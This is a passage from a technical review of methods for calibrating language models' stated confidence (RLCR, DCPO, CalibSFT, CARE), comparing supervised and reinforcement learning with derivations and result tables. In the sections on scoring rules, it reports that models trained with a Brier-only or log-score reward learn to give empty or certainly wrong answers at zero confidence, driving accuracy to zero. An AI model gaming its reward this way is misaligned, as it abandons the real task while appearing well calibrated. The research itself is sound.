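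DPO gives nearly the same result, through the preference collapse described earlier. With the study's β of 0.05, the odds of "Yes" at the optimum are the starting odds times (*p*/(1 − *p*))<sup>20</sup>. If the starting odds are even, the confidence is 0.02 when 45% of the answers are correct and 0.98 when 55% are.

### Comparing the prediction with the reported curves

The derivation predicts that after GRPO or DPO, self-evaluation confidence should jump from near 0 to near 1 as accuracy passes 50%, whereas after SFT it should rise along with accuracy. The researchers sorted each model's answers into ten equal groups by confidence. These are the middle groups for TriviaQA without documents, with accuracy first and average confidence second:

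| Group, from lowest confidence | Before finetuning | SFT | GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3rd | 0.24, 0.23 | 0.15, 0.23 | 0.17, 0.00 | 0.18, 0.00 |
| 4th | 0.34, 0.98 | 0.23, 0.31 | 0.30, 0.00 | 0.27, 0.00 |
| 5th | 0.45, 1.00 | 0.44, 0.46 | 0.44, 0.01 | 0.42, 0.29 |
| 6th | 0.59, 1.00 | 0.64, 0.64 | 0.67, 0.96 | 0.62, 1.00 |
| 7th | 0.74, 1.00 | 0.81, 0.78 | 0.79, 1.00 | 0.88, 1.00 |

The match is very good. Between the fifth and sixth groups, accuracy after GRPO rises from 44% to 67% and confidence from 0.01 to 0.96.

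The table also explains the drop in ECE that accuracy couldn't explain. The original model's confidence was already all-or-nothing, but it jumped from low to high somewhere between 24% and 34% accuracy, so the model was almost certain of answers that were wrong two times out of three. GRPO and DPO moved the jump to about 50%, which minimizes mistakes when confidence is all-or-nothing. The fourth and fifth groups alone contributed 0.118 to the original model's ECE of 0.255, and 0.074 after GRPO. So on this task the reward improved the model's confidence, as far as confidence with only two levels can improve.

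Fixed-answer tasks show no jump, because confidence is measured as the probability of the option the model chose, and the most probable option can't have a probability near 0. The derivation predicts confidence near 1 throughout, and the results roughly match. In the least confident tenth of CommonsenseQA answers, the GRPO model was right 48% of the time with an average confidence of 0.90, while the SFT model was right 46% of the time with an average confidence of 0.46.

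The SFT model's calibration errors were smaller and of a different kind. On TriviaQA, its confidence was slightly too high when it was usually wrong (0.12 for a group of answers that was 5% correct) and slightly too low when it was usually right (0.94 for a group that was 98% correct). On HellaSwag, it was underconfident by about 4 percentage points.

The experiment can't show that GRPO creates all-or-nothing confidence, since the model had it from the start. Xie and colleagues say that Qwen3 models finish their training with GRPO, so they present SFT as restoring a calibration that reinforcement learning had destroyed, but this history is uncertain for the 4B model they used. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes GRPO for the largest models, while the original 4B model learned mainly by matching the outputs and token probabilities of larger ones. The study used a later release of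 the 4B model, which that report doesn't cover. Reinforcement learning may still be the ultimate cause, since a model that copies an overconfident teacher's probabilities would presumably become overconfident too.

Not every released model starts out this way. Without finetuning, the 9-billion-parameter GLM-4 had an ECE between 0.016 and 0.086 on the fixed-answer tasks, but its self-evaluation was poor, with an ECE of 0.315 on TriviaQA.

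### Supervision or the scoring rule

All three methods used the same grades but differed in how they scored the model's reply to the yes/no question. SFT used a proper scoring rule, and the other two didn't. The result doesn't show that supervised training calibrates models while reinforcement learning fails to. SFT here included training on graded answers, and ordinary SFT on answers alone might have done much worse on the three free-text tasks.

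The fixed-answer tasks are less affected because cross-entropy on a short label already scores the confidence the researchers measured. SFT lowered average ECE on these four tasks from 0.165 to 0.022.

Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) compared SFT with GRPO in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, using only answer labels, 500 per task. For the original Qwen3-4B, SFT cut ECE on CommonsenseQA from 0.210 to 0.088, while GRPO cut it to 0.170. On OpenBookQA, which was not in the training data, ECE was 0.107 before finetuning, 0.048 after SFT and 0.067 after GRPO. So SFT's advantage doesn't depend on self-evaluation data, at least when the answer is a single letter.

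That study has its own confound, because the GRPO models reasoned before answering and the SFT models didn't. Yaldiz and colleagues show that reasoning alone can make the final answer letter look certain. When they sampled 64 responses per question from the untuned models, the letter had a probability above 0.99 in 95% to nearly 100% of them. When they replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning that supported a different answer, the model switched its answer in at least 92% of cases and was again almost certain. They conclude that the answer is already settled in the reasoning and the final letter only repeats it.

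They argue that GRPO fails because it has no well-calibrated responses to reinforce. That explanation is incomplete, since a reward of 1 or 0 wouldn't favor a calibrated response over an overconfident one with the same answer. Copying also can't explain the yes/no results in *Know When You're Wrong*, where the researchers took the confidence from the first token after the question, before any new reasoning.

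A cleaner test keeps reinforcement learning and changes the reward. *SanSi* (Gan, Lee and Kang, 2026) does this with a model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. Answers are sampled from the model, and each is rewarded with its correctness (1 or 0) minus the probability the model gave it. On the yes/no question, the average reward is *p* − *s* for "Yes" and *s* − *p* for "No". "Yes" therefore has the higher average reward when *s* is below *p*, and "No" does when *s* is above *p*, so training settles at *s* = *p*. In expectation, these updates follow the gradient of the Brier score, provided the algorithm omits GRPO's rescaling of rewards within each group.

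They compared this with supervised training on the same data and random seeds, with cross-entropy plus the Brier score as the loss. The reward version also used that loss for the first 200 of its 1,000 steps. On about 10,000 test questions, accuracy was 71.7% with the reward and 72.0% with supervised training. ECE was 0.076 with the reward and 0.093 with supervised training, and it was lower with the reward in all three repetitions. The AUROC for separating right from wrong answers was nearly the same (0.793 and 0.795). With a proper score, reinforcement learning calibrated this model at least as well as supervised training did.

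Supervised training can even do worse than reinforcement learning. *LoVeC* (2025) trained models to state their confidence within long answers. GRPO with a reward for accurate confidence improved calibration, but reworking SFT as a regression on the confidence scores did not help.

The scoring rule therefore explains more of the difference than the choice between supervised and reinforcement learning. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) suggests choosing between those two on practical grounds. If the right answer is known, training directly on a scoring rule reaches the same optimum without sampling noise. Reinforcement learning is useful when the only feedback is whether the chosen action was right, as when a system forwards a message to one department and gets no feedback on which other department could have handled it.

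### Deciding when to look something up

Xie and colleagues tested the practical value of calibration with a system that retrieves documents only when the model's confidence is low. The model first answers a TriviaQA question from memory. If its self-evaluation confidence is below a chosen threshold, the system retrieves documents, the model answers again, and the system keeps the answer with the higher confidence.

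They compared the original model with the SFT version. Gains are in percentage points of accuracy over answering everything from memory:

| Threshold | Questions looked up, original | Gain, original | Questions looked up, SFT | Gain, SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25.0% | 9.1 | 1.6% | 0.8 |
| 0.7 | 29.0% | 10.2 | 57.6% | 18.8 |
| 0.9 | 30.6% | 10.6 | 83.5% | 19.7 |
| Always look up | 100% | 17.8 | 100% | 19.8 |

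With the SFT model, changing the threshold controls how many questions the system looks up. At 0.7, the system gets 95% of the possible gain with 58% of the lookups. Changing the threshold has little effect with the original model, because about 70% of its answers have a confidence near 1, including many that are wrong. The experiment did not include the GRPO model, but its confidence on TriviaQA was near 0 for half the answers and near 1 for the other half, so almost any threshold would make it look up about half the questions. That is reasonable if a lookup is worthwhile only for answers that are more likely wrong than right. If lookups take little time or money, a user would also want to check answers that are 70% likely to be right, but the GRPO model's confidence barely distinguishes those from answers that are 95% likely to be right.

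The original model's confidences still contain useful information, though. Its AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.829, so the tiny differences between confidences that all round to 1 help separate right answers from wrong ones. Thresholds extremely close to 1, or temperature scaling, could make some of this information usable, but the researchers tried neither. When the two models looked up a similar share of questions, the SFT model gained only slightly more accuracy, 8.3 points from looking up 19.4% of questions compared with the original model's 7.9 points from 21.5%. The original model still had higher total accuracy, about 62% to 61%, because SFT had lowered accuracy without lookups from 54.2% to 52.5%.

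## Rewarding correct answers, with and without a reward for accurate confidence

In July 2025, Damani and colleagues at MIT published the comparison mentioned at the start. They trained one copy of the base model Qwen2.5-7B with a correctness-only reward and another with RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which subtracts the Brier score of the model's stated confidence from that reward. The RLCR model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with that answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1. The correctness-only model writes only its reasoning and an answer, so to get a confidence from it at test time, the researchers added the start of a sentence, which the model completed with a number from 0 to 100.

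One of their two training sets came from HotpotQA, where each question has ten paragraphs, two of which contain the facts needed for the answer. The researchers took 20,000 of these questions and removed both supporting paragraphs from a third of them, one from another third, and none from the rest. Every question kept eight paragraphs, so the number of paragraphs did not indicate whether any supporting ones were missing.

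One question, given without either supporting paragraph, was about the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas. The correctness-only model answered "American". The RLCR model wrote that he had appeared in French and Italian films but that no paragraph gave his nationality, and it answered "French" with a confidence of 0.4.

The other training set had 15,000 math problems from the Big-Math collection. They all have numerical answers, which software can check reliably, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solves each at most 70% of the time.

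### Why the combined reward doesn't encourage wrong answers

A model can get a perfect Brier score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. Damani and colleagues prove that the correctness reward removes this incentive. Let *p* be the probability that an answer is right and *q* the stated confidence. The expected reward is

$$p-\bigl[p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\bigr]=p-p(1-p)-(q-p)^2$$
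$$=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The best confidence *q* to state for any answer is the probability *p* that it is correct, which gives an expected reward of *p*². This rises with *p*, so the best policy is to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true probability. If "Astana" has a 60% chance of being right and "Almaty" 30%, the expected rewards at those confidences are 0.36 and 0.09. A deliberately wrong answer stated with 0% confidence earns 0.

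With the Brier score alone, the best expected reward is −*p*(1 − *p*), which is 0 whether the answer is certain to be wrong or certain to be right. When the researchers trained the correctness-only model with this reward, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, and its accuracy fell to zero.

The proof extends to other scores. Let λ be the reward for a right answer, and let *S*(*q*, 1) and *S*(*q*, 0) be the penalties for stating *q* when the answer is right and wrong. With honest confidence, the expected reward is

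$$W(p)=\lambda p-p\,S(p,1)-(1-p)\,S(p,0)$$

When *p* rises a little, so does the stated confidence. The change in confidence has no first-order effect of its own, because a proper score is already at its best where *q* = *p*. That leaves

$$W'(p)=\lambda-\bigl[S(p,1)-S(p,0)\bigr]$$

A more accurate answer therefore never receives a lower reward, as long as the difference in brackets is at most λ. For the Brier score the difference is (1 − *p*)² − *p*² = 1 − 2*p*, which is at most 1, so a correctness reward of 1 is just large enough. Any bounded proper score works if λ is large enough.

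The theorem rules out an incentive to answer badly, but RLCR rewards improvement less on questions the model usually gets wrong. Raising the chance of success from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03 to the expected reward, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. A correctness-only reward adds 0.1 in both cases.

### Why the log score can fail

The logarithmic score is also proper, but its penalty for a right answer stated with very low confidence has no upper limit. If it replaces the Brier score, the reward is 1 + ln *q* for a right answer and ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one. These are the expected rewards when the model states its true chance of being right:

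| Chance of being right | With the Brier score | With the log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.06 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 65% | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

With the log score, an honest attempt with a 50% chance of success receives less reward on average than an answer that is certain to be wrong. Attempting the question yields more reward only if the chance of success is above about 65%.

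Damani and colleagues confirmed this on an artificial task. The model saw up to five random draws from five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. It could also answer −1, which was never right. After training with the Brier version, the model was right 34.4% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02. With the log version, it answered −1 with a confidence of 0 almost every time, so it had perfect calibration and an accuracy of zero.

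They saw no such collapse when they trained on the modified HotpotQA questions. Accuracy on ordinary HotpotQA was 59.5% with the log score and 62.1% with the Brier score. But ordinary HotpotQA questions include both supporting paragraphs, so a model that gives up only when evidence is missing could still score well on them.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, did find that kind of selective giving up. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on similarly modified questions and, separately, on ordinary HotpotQA. Each column gives accuracy:

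| Reward | Modified, easy | Modified, medium | Modified, hard | Ordinary HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 65.7% |
| With Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 65.0% |
| With Brier score, double weight | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 65.1% |
| With log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 64.7% |

The results closely match the theory. Doubling the weight of the Brier score makes the expected reward *p* − 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is negative when *p* is below 0.5. The doubled Brier score therefore does less damage than the log score, and both do proportionally the most damage on the hard questions. On ordinary HotpotQA, where the model is right about two-thirds of the time, neither does much damage.

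The log score is usable with a smaller weight. With a weight of about 0.19, giving up gives a higher expected reward than an honest attempt only if the chance of success is below about 1 in 75, and Tan and colleagues found almost no loss of accuracy on the modified questions.

### Results on HotpotQA

Damani and colleagues also paired the correctness-only model with a classifier. This is a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B, which they trained on the first model's graded solutions to predict whether each was right, much as in calibration tuning. The table compares the methods on 1,000 ordinary HotpotQA questions and on six datasets that weren't used in training:

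| Method | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, six others | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR almost eliminated calibration error. Its accuracy was 0.9 points lower than the correctness-only model's, well within the margin of error of about 3 points. Later studies, however, report larger accuracy losses on some tasks.

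The paper's claim that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration is true on the six other datasets, where ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. On HotpotQA itself, ECE fell because accuracy rose by 23 points while the model remained almost certain of everything. In both cases, the model's stated confidence was useless for finding errors.

RLCR also worked on questions with missing evidence. On 500 held-out modified questions, it had an accuracy of 44.4%, an ECE of 0.08 and an AUROC of 0.80. The classifier did slightly worse, with an ECE of 0.13 and an AUROC of 0.77.

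The improvement was less complete in other models. With OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, ECE on HotpotQA was 0.38 after correctness-only training and 0.09 after RLCR. With Qwen3-8B, the corresponding values were 0.36 and 0.23. AUROC after RLCR was 0.58 in both models, so their confidence still distinguished correct answers from wrong ones poorly.

The low ECE on HotpotQA also depends on how the researchers graded the answers. They counted an answer as right only if it matched the reference exactly. The reference for Jacques Sernas is "Lithuanian-born French", so "French" would count as wrong. In *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026) used a language model to grade the published RLCR model's answers on HotpotQA and measured 86.1% accuracy. The grader may have been lenient, but much of the gap between this figure and the exact-match accuracy probably comes from right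 answers in different words. The model learned the probability of an exact match, so a person who grades by meaning would find it underconfident.

### Confidence on unfamiliar tasks

An average ECE of 0.21 on the six other datasets is better than 0.46, but it is still far from calibrated. The size of the error varied widely:

| Dataset | RLCR accuracy | RLCR ECE |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 12.1% | 0.34 |
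| GPQA | 41.5% | 0.16 |
| MATH-500 | 45.4% | 0.19 |
| TriviaQA | 60.8% | 0.06 |
| GSM8K | 86.3% | 0.20 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.3% | 0.30 |

On SimpleQA the model must have been overconfident, since an accuracy of 12% leaves little room for underconfidence. On CommonsenseQA and GSM8K it must have been mostly underconfident, since its high accuracy left little room for overconfidence. The error is smallest on TriviaQA, where accuracy is about the same as on HotpotQA. This suggests the model carried over its usual level of confidence from training and adjusted it too little for easier and harder tasks.

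A calculation supports this. A model with the same accuracy that always stated 62% confidence, which is its accuracy on HotpotQA, would have an average ECE of 0.24 on these datasets. RLCR's 0.21 is only slightly lower, and the classifier's 0.24 is the same.

Rodriguez and Rohrbach's tests support the same conclusion. They used Platt scaling, fitted to HotpotQA training questions, to correct each model's overall confidence. The average ECE on the six other datasets was then 0.274 for RLCR and 0.279 for the correctness-only model. Most of RLCR's calibration advantage on new tasks therefore comes from lower overall confidence, which a developer could achieve with much less computation.

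RLCR's confidence still separates correct answers from incorrect ones better, however. After the same rescaling, AUROC was 0.677 for RLCR and 0.501 for the correctness-only model. RLCR's confidence therefore helps a user decide which answers to check on a new task, even though its values are unreliable there. The university's own account, MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, describes RLCR as fixing overconfidence without giving up any accuracy. That is a fair summary of the HotpotQA results, but "fixes" is too strong for SimpleQA, where the model's confidence was still about 34 points too high.

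### The classifier as a rival

On math, the classifier did better than RLCR. The first three columns of results are averages over Big-Math, MATH-500 and GSM8K, and the last three are averages over five datasets on other subjects:

| Method | Accuracy, math | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other subjects | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 | 47.8% | 0.45 | 0.53 |
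| Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Correctness only, with classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 | 52.5% | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| RLCR after supervised warm-up | 72.2% | 0.08 | 0.78 | 43.8% | 0.18 | 0.66 |

The classifier matched RLCR's calibration on math and was much better at distinguishing right from wrong solutions. RLCR did better on other subjects, though neither distinguished right from wrong answers well there.

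In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) found the same pattern after training on math. With Qwen3-8B, a separate confidence model had a higher AUROC than RLCR on math (0.83 vs. 0.76) but a lower one on other subjects (0.57 vs. 0.66). With Qwen2.5-7B, the separate model's AUROC was 0.14 higher than RLCR's on math and 0.03 lower on other subjects.

Rodriguez and Rohrbach compared the methods with a measure closer to practical use. Suppose a user accepts answers above a confidence threshold, sends the rest to an expert, and can tolerate errors in 5% of the accepted answers. The measure is the largest share of answers the user can accept within that limit. For the math-trained models, this share averaged 33.6% with the classifier and only 0.8% with RLCR across the three math sets. For the HotpotQA-trained models, RLCR did better on HotpotQA, with 34.7% against 14.2% for the classifier.

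RLCR's figure on math is very low partly because the model nearly always states its confidence to one decimal place, so many answers share the same value. If a tenth of the answers at the highest common value are wrong, a user who can tolerate only 5% errors has no threshold to choose. The classifier doesn't have this problem because it outputs a continuous score.

Rodriguez and Rohrbach's own method, CARE, addresses this within reinforcement learning. It pools several hundred answers to different questions and finds the confidence threshold that accepts as many of them as possible while keeping errors below a limit, such as 5%. The model earns a reward when its confidence in a right answer is above the threshold or its confidence in a wrong answer is below it. The reward also encourages a wider variety of confidence scores. With CARE, a user with a 5% limit could accept 42.4% of the math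 answers and 74.7% of the HotpotQA answers. CARE doesn't aim for calibration, and even after rescaling, its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.080, compared with 0.019 for RLCR.

The classifier's main drawback is that a developer has to train and run a second large model. Its poor transfer may not be a limit of the method, though. It was trained on graded answers from only one kind of task, and Kadavath and colleagues found that a predictor trained on four kinds of task did better on a new one. A fairer test on unfamiliar tasks would train both RLCR and the classifier on a wider mix of tasks.

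### The effect of a supervised warm-up

On math, the RLCR model's analyses of its own uncertainty were often generic. To improve them, Damani and colleagues finetuned the base model before RLCR training on 500 of its own solutions, each followed by an analysis written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. These examples contained no confidence scores. With this warm-up, RLCR had the best calibration of any method in the table, but its accuracy on other subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. On CommonsenseQA, it fell from 90.1% to 77.6%.

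Most of the drop in accuracy came from how the model formatted its answers. The researchers at first suspected that it had lost knowledge, but when they read its responses, they found that it often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field, as if every question were a math problem. After they added a line to the prompt telling it not to do this, accuracy rose to 49.8%.

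The better prompt also reduced the warm-up's advantage in confidence. On other subjects, ECE rose from 0.18 to 0.21 and AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.62. Answering a question about a person with a number is an easy mistake to spot, so the bad formatting may have made the model's confidence look better at separating right answers from wrong ones than it was.

A different warm-up suggests that the accuracy loss is avoidable. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, start from the observation that untrained models state the same few high numbers for nearly all their answers. Reinforcement learning can reward only the confidence scores that the model actually tries. If the model states a given number with probability π, the gradient for that number is

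$$\pi\,(u-\bar u)$$

where *u* is the expected reward for stating it and *ū* is the model's current average.

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states 0.9 in 98% of its samples and 0.3 in the other 2%. The gradient toward 0.3 is then 0.007. If the model stated each number half the time, the gradient would be 0.09, about 13 times as large. A model that starts out nearly always confident is therefore slow to learn to state lower confidence.

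Their RLCR model, based on Qwen3-8B, kept this narrow range. Its accuracy was 39.1 points lower on MinervaMath, a hard math set, than on MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7 points lower.

The warm-up, CalibSFT, samples 50 responses to each training question. The target confidence for a response is halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the response's outcome, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, right responses get a target of 0.8 and wrong ones get 0.3, which average to the success rate of 0.6. The training set contains equal numbers of responses for each target value, so the model practices stating the whole range of confidence levels. It learns to state low confidence after its wrong answers, but the loss excludes the reasoning in those responses so that the model doesn't learn to imitate it.

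These are the results on eight math sets and eight sets on other subjects:

| Method | Accuracy, math | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other subjects | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.145 | 0.824 | 44.0% | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| RLCR after CalibSFT | 67.2% | 0.086 | 0.863 | 45.7% | 0.182 | 0.713 |

The warm-up improved every measure, most of all calibration on other subjects. It also helped four other methods that reward accurate confidence.

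The narrow starting range may also explain a weak result from Damani and colleagues. They took the finished correctness-only model, which was almost always certain, and continued training only its analysis and confidence with the Brier score. Accuracy held at 62.0% and ECE on HotpotQA fell to 0.08, but AUROC reached only 0.53, so the model had become less confident overall while its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Training for accuracy first and confidence afterwards may still work, since a method of that kind discriminated about as well as RLCR in Wang and colleagues' comparison.

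### Weighting votes by confidence

Stated confidence can also improve accuracy when a model answers the same question several times. Damani and colleagues add up the confidences stated for each answer and choose the answer with the highest total, instead of taking the usual majority vote. If the model answers "Almaty" three times, with confidences of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3, and "Astana" twice, with confidences of 0.7 and 0.6, this method chooses "Astana" by 1.3 to 0.8, even though "Almaty" has more votes.

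On average over HotpotQA and the six other datasets, weighting the RLCR model's votes by its confidence was more accurate than an ordinary majority vote, choosing the single most confident answer, or weighting votes by the probability of the generated text. This method needs no extra model. It would have little effect with the correctness-only model, because that model's confidences are nearly equal and its votes would therefore have nearly equal weight.

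A model's confidences in different answers to the same question should also be consistent. Only one city can be the capital of Kazakhstan, so a model that gives "Astana" 0.7 in one sample shouldn't give "Almaty" 0.6 in another. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model's average confidences in its different answers added up to about 1, as they should. On unfamiliar datasets the total was often above 1, though less so than for the model rewarded only for correctness.

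Sampling several analyses of the same answer and averaging the resulting confidences improved the Brier score only slightly, because the analyses mostly led to similar numbers. Averaging can remove noise between analyses, but it does not correct the model's confidence in an answer it consistently overrates.

### Whether reasoning about uncertainty helps

RLCR changes both the reward and the response, since the model also writes an analysis of its uncertainty. To separate the two, Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis and told the correctness-only model to write one:

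| Model | Tokens per response, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, six others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 92 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with analysis | 224 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| RLCR, without analysis | 113 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| RLCR | 249 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The reward accounts for most of the improvement in calibration. Without the analysis, the RLCR model is still much better calibrated than the correctness-only model, and its responses are nearly as short. Adding the analysis improves calibration a little more but more than doubles the length of the responses. This comparison may overstate the benefit of the analysis, because the RLCR model always wrote one in training. A model trained with the same reward but no analysis might have been just as well calibrated.

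Another experiment tested whether the analyses contain useful information about correctness. Damani and colleagues trained classifiers of three sizes on the correctness-only model's responses, and others on RLCR responses with the final confidence score removed. The two kinds of classifier did about equally well at 7 billion parameters, but at 0.5 and 1.5 billion, those given the analyses did better. The researchers conclude that a large classifier can judge a solution directly, while a small one benefits from explicit reasons for doubt.

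A simpler explanation for the small classifiers' advantage is that they may be relying on the confidence stated in the analysis, without using the reasons for it. The analysis of the Jacques Sernas answer ends by describing confidence in it as "relatively low", and the analysis in one of the paper's math examples even gives the number, 0.6. Such remarks remain after the separate confidence score is removed.

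## Whether a confidence reward costs accuracy: mathematics and code

Damani and colleagues found that RLCR, which subtracts a Brier score from the correctness reward, hardly reduced accuracy. Ma and colleagues found that the same reward clearly reduced accuracy on harder math problems and on programming. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B with plain GRPO, with RLCR, and with their own method, DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization), which separates the goals of accuracy and calibration.

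### How DCPO separates the answer from the confidence

RLCR gives each response a single reward, and GRPO applies it to every token, so a good or bad confidence score also changes the probability of the reasoning that came before it. Suppose a model writes eight solutions to a problem. It states a confidence of 0.5 in seven of them, of which one is right and six are wrong. The eighth is wrong, with a stated confidence of 0. The RLCR rewards are 0.75 for the right solution, −0.25 for each of the six wrong ones, and 0 for the eighth. The average is −0.09, which is below the eighth solution's reward, so training makes its wrong reasoning more likely. Under a correctness-only reward, a wrong solution is always below average if the group contains a right one.

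DCPO splits the response at a marker. The reasoning and the answer come before the marker, and their reward is 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. The confidence comes after it, and its reward is

$$-\,|q-t|,\qquad t=\lambda\,\bar r+(1-\lambda)\,r$$

where *q* is the stated confidence, *r* is 1 or 0 for this response, *r̄* is the success rate of the whole group of eight, and λ is 0.5. The target *t* is therefore halfway between the group's success rate and the response's own outcome, as in the CalibSFT warm-up. In the example it is 0.56 for the right solution and 0.06 for the wrong ones.

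DCPO compares each kind of reward with its own group average. It then uses the correctness reward to update only the tokens before the marker, and the confidence reward to update only the tokens after it. This makes the eighth solution's reasoning less likely and its confidence of 0 more likely.

Absolute distance is not a proper scoring rule, and the mixed target reduces this problem without removing it. Suppose a model solves a problem 60% of the time and can't tell its right solutions from its wrong ones. The target is 0.8 for right solutions and 0.3 for wrong ones. The average distance is smallest at the more common target, so the reward is highest when the model reports 0.8 confidence instead of 0.6. The paper's proof that DCPO leads to honest confidence assumes a strictly proper score, so it doesn't apply to the reward the researchers used.

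### Results on mathematics and code

The researchers trained on DeepScaleR, a collection of math problems, and tested on MATH-500 and four sets of problems from the AMC and AIME competitions. The AMC is for American high-school students, and the harder AIME is for top AMC scorers. The table gives averages over the five tests. CCGSPG is another method that mixes the two goals, by changing GRPO's updates according to the model's token confidence.

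| Method | Kind of confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Token | 49.0% | 0.311 |
| | Stated | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| GRPO | Token | 60.4% | 0.248 |
| | Stated | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| CCGSPG | Token | 57.6% | 0.230 |
| RLCR | Stated | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | Stated | 60.8% | 0.128 |

DCPO was about as accurate as GRPO and slightly better calibrated than RLCR. Its confidence also separated correct from incorrect answers better than RLCR's did, with an average AUROC of 0.91 on MATH-500 and the two AIME sets, compared with 0.74. Its responses were no longer than GRPO's, at about 1,300 tokens.

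RLCR's accuracy was 3.9 points below GRPO's, but GRPO lost 3 points when it was also prompted for a confidence score. When both give a confidence score, the gap is 0.9 points. The output format doesn't fully explain RLCR's lower accuracy, because RLCR was trained with that format and GRPO was not. DCPO also used the format and lost no accuracy.

About three-quarters of the 3.9 points come from the two AIME sets, which have only 30 problems each. On the 2024 set, RLCR scored 32.8% and GRPO 42.5%, a difference of about three problems. On MATH-500, the scores were 90.2% and 90.4%.

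The programming results show a similar pattern on larger differences in difficulty. LiveCodeBench contains recent contest problems, and HumanEval+ asks for short Python functions:

| Method | Accuracy, LiveCodeBench v5 | Accuracy, LiveCodeBench v6 | Accuracy, HumanEval+ | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 32.0% | 27.8% | 94.4% | 0.287 |
| RLCR | 26.7% | 24.8% | 93.1% | 0.186 |
| DCPO | 31.4% | 28.3% | 94.7% | 0.175 |

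Ma and colleagues also conclude that adding a classifier to a finished GRPO model is not enough, since theirs had an ECE of 0.271 on math and an AUROC of 0.575. But their classifier was a small network whose only input was token probabilities. Damani and colleagues trained a full language model that read the solution, and it was much better at separating correct solutions from incorrect ones.

### Which parts of DCPO matter

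The researchers removed one part of DCPO at a time and repeated the math tests:

| Version | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Full DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| Target is the group's success rate only | 60.5% | 0.209 |
| Target is the response's own outcome only | 58.7% | 0.138 |
| No separation of the two rewards' updates | 57.3% | 0.258 |
| Off-policy training (not on the current model's own responses) | 56.3% | 0.223 |

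Removing the separation lowered accuracy by 3.5 points and doubled ECE. This is the most direct evidence for DCPO's main idea, because the data and the target stayed the same. But RLCR doesn't separate the updates either, and its ECE was 0.139, so mixing them can't fully explain the poor calibration here.

The version trained on the group target was the best calibrated on MATH-500, with an ECE of 0.038, but on the 2025 AIME set its ECE was 0.433, compared with 0.130 for full DCPO. The AIME result is surprising. A group's success rate estimates a probability, so even an absolute distance rewards the model for reporting it honestly, and this version should have been the best calibrated there too. It may have done worse because every solution in a group gets the same target, so the model never practices spotting a flaw in a particular solution. That skill matters more on AIME, where most solutions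 are wrong.

### Does correctness-only training end in a single response?

Ma and colleagues support their method with two propositions. One is that correctness-only training, without a term that keeps responses varied, must end with all the probability on a single right response. Their proof shows only that this is one optimal endpoint, since any mixture of right responses is optimal. For example, if "Astana" and "The capital is Astana" are both right, a model that writes each half the time earns the same reward as one that always writes the first.

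Showing that the model collapses onto one response requires an assumption about how training changes it, and ordinary gradient updates justify part of that assumption. Each update pushes a response by its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Suppose two right responses have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, and the model is right 60% of the time, so a right response's reward is 0.4 above average. The pushes are 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, so the more common response pulls ahead. But GRPO makes no update when all eight sampled responses are right, which can happen long before only one response is left.

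A model that always gives a right answer to a question should be certain of it, so collapse on that question alone wouldn't be overconfidence. Collapse is harmful when the certainty carries over to questions the model gets wrong. The paper argues that it must carry over to very similar inputs because a network's outputs change continuously, but continuity doesn't determine how similar the inputs have to be.

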